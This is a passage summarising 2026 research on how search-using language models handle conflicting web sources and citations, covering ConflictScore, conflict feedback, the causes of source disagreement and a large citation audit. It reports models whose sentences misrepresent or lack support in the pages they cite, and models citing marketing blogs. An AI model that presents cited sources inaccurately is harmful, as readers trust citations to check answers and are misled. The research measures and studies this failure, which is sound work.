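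*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's finished answer into separate claims, checks each claim against every document, and counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. In reports that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote from conflicting web pages, 51% of claims were of this kind. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered the figure only to 50%. The measure may understate the benefit of these instructions, because when a report gives one side's view and then the other's, both sentences can still be counted as conflicts.

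Showing a model where its claims conflict with the sources worked better. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions using ten search results, then told them which of their claims the results contradicted and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% with a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. Among questions where the method found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. One model changed its correct answer about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore to a wrong one because several authoritative-looking pages were wrong.

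How a system should present a disagreement depends on its cause. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates differences of opinion, outdated information and misinformation. On a matter of opinion, the reader needs to hear both sides. If last month's page lists a bridge as open and this morning's notice lists it as closed, the reader mainly needs the notice and its date. Presenting a false claim and a well-supported correction as two equal views would mislead the reader.

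### Do the cited pages support the answers?

Citations let readers check an answer if the cited pages support it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the model's sentence misrepresented the page or had no support in it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

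Models that were good at choosing suitable sources were often bad at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources only 12% of the time, but 30% of the sources it cited were unsuitable. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers misrepresented at least one source, cited an unsuitable one, or cited one written for a purpose that conflicted with the question, such as an advertisement cited for a fact.

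GPT-4o-mini made these judgments, and it agreed well with human annotators on samples. The suitability scores again depend only on the type of source, so they would penalise an expert's blog. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, and they think the missing ones would have made the results worse.

The company behind a model accounted for 96% of the variation between models in source suitability and 88% in faithfulness. Chance alone would produce only about 44% with two models from each of five companies. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18% of its sources and its ordinary model 34%, but their sources were about equally suitable. A better model may therefore report its sources more faithfully, but choosing better sources probably requires changing the search system.

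On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations did not support what the models wrote.
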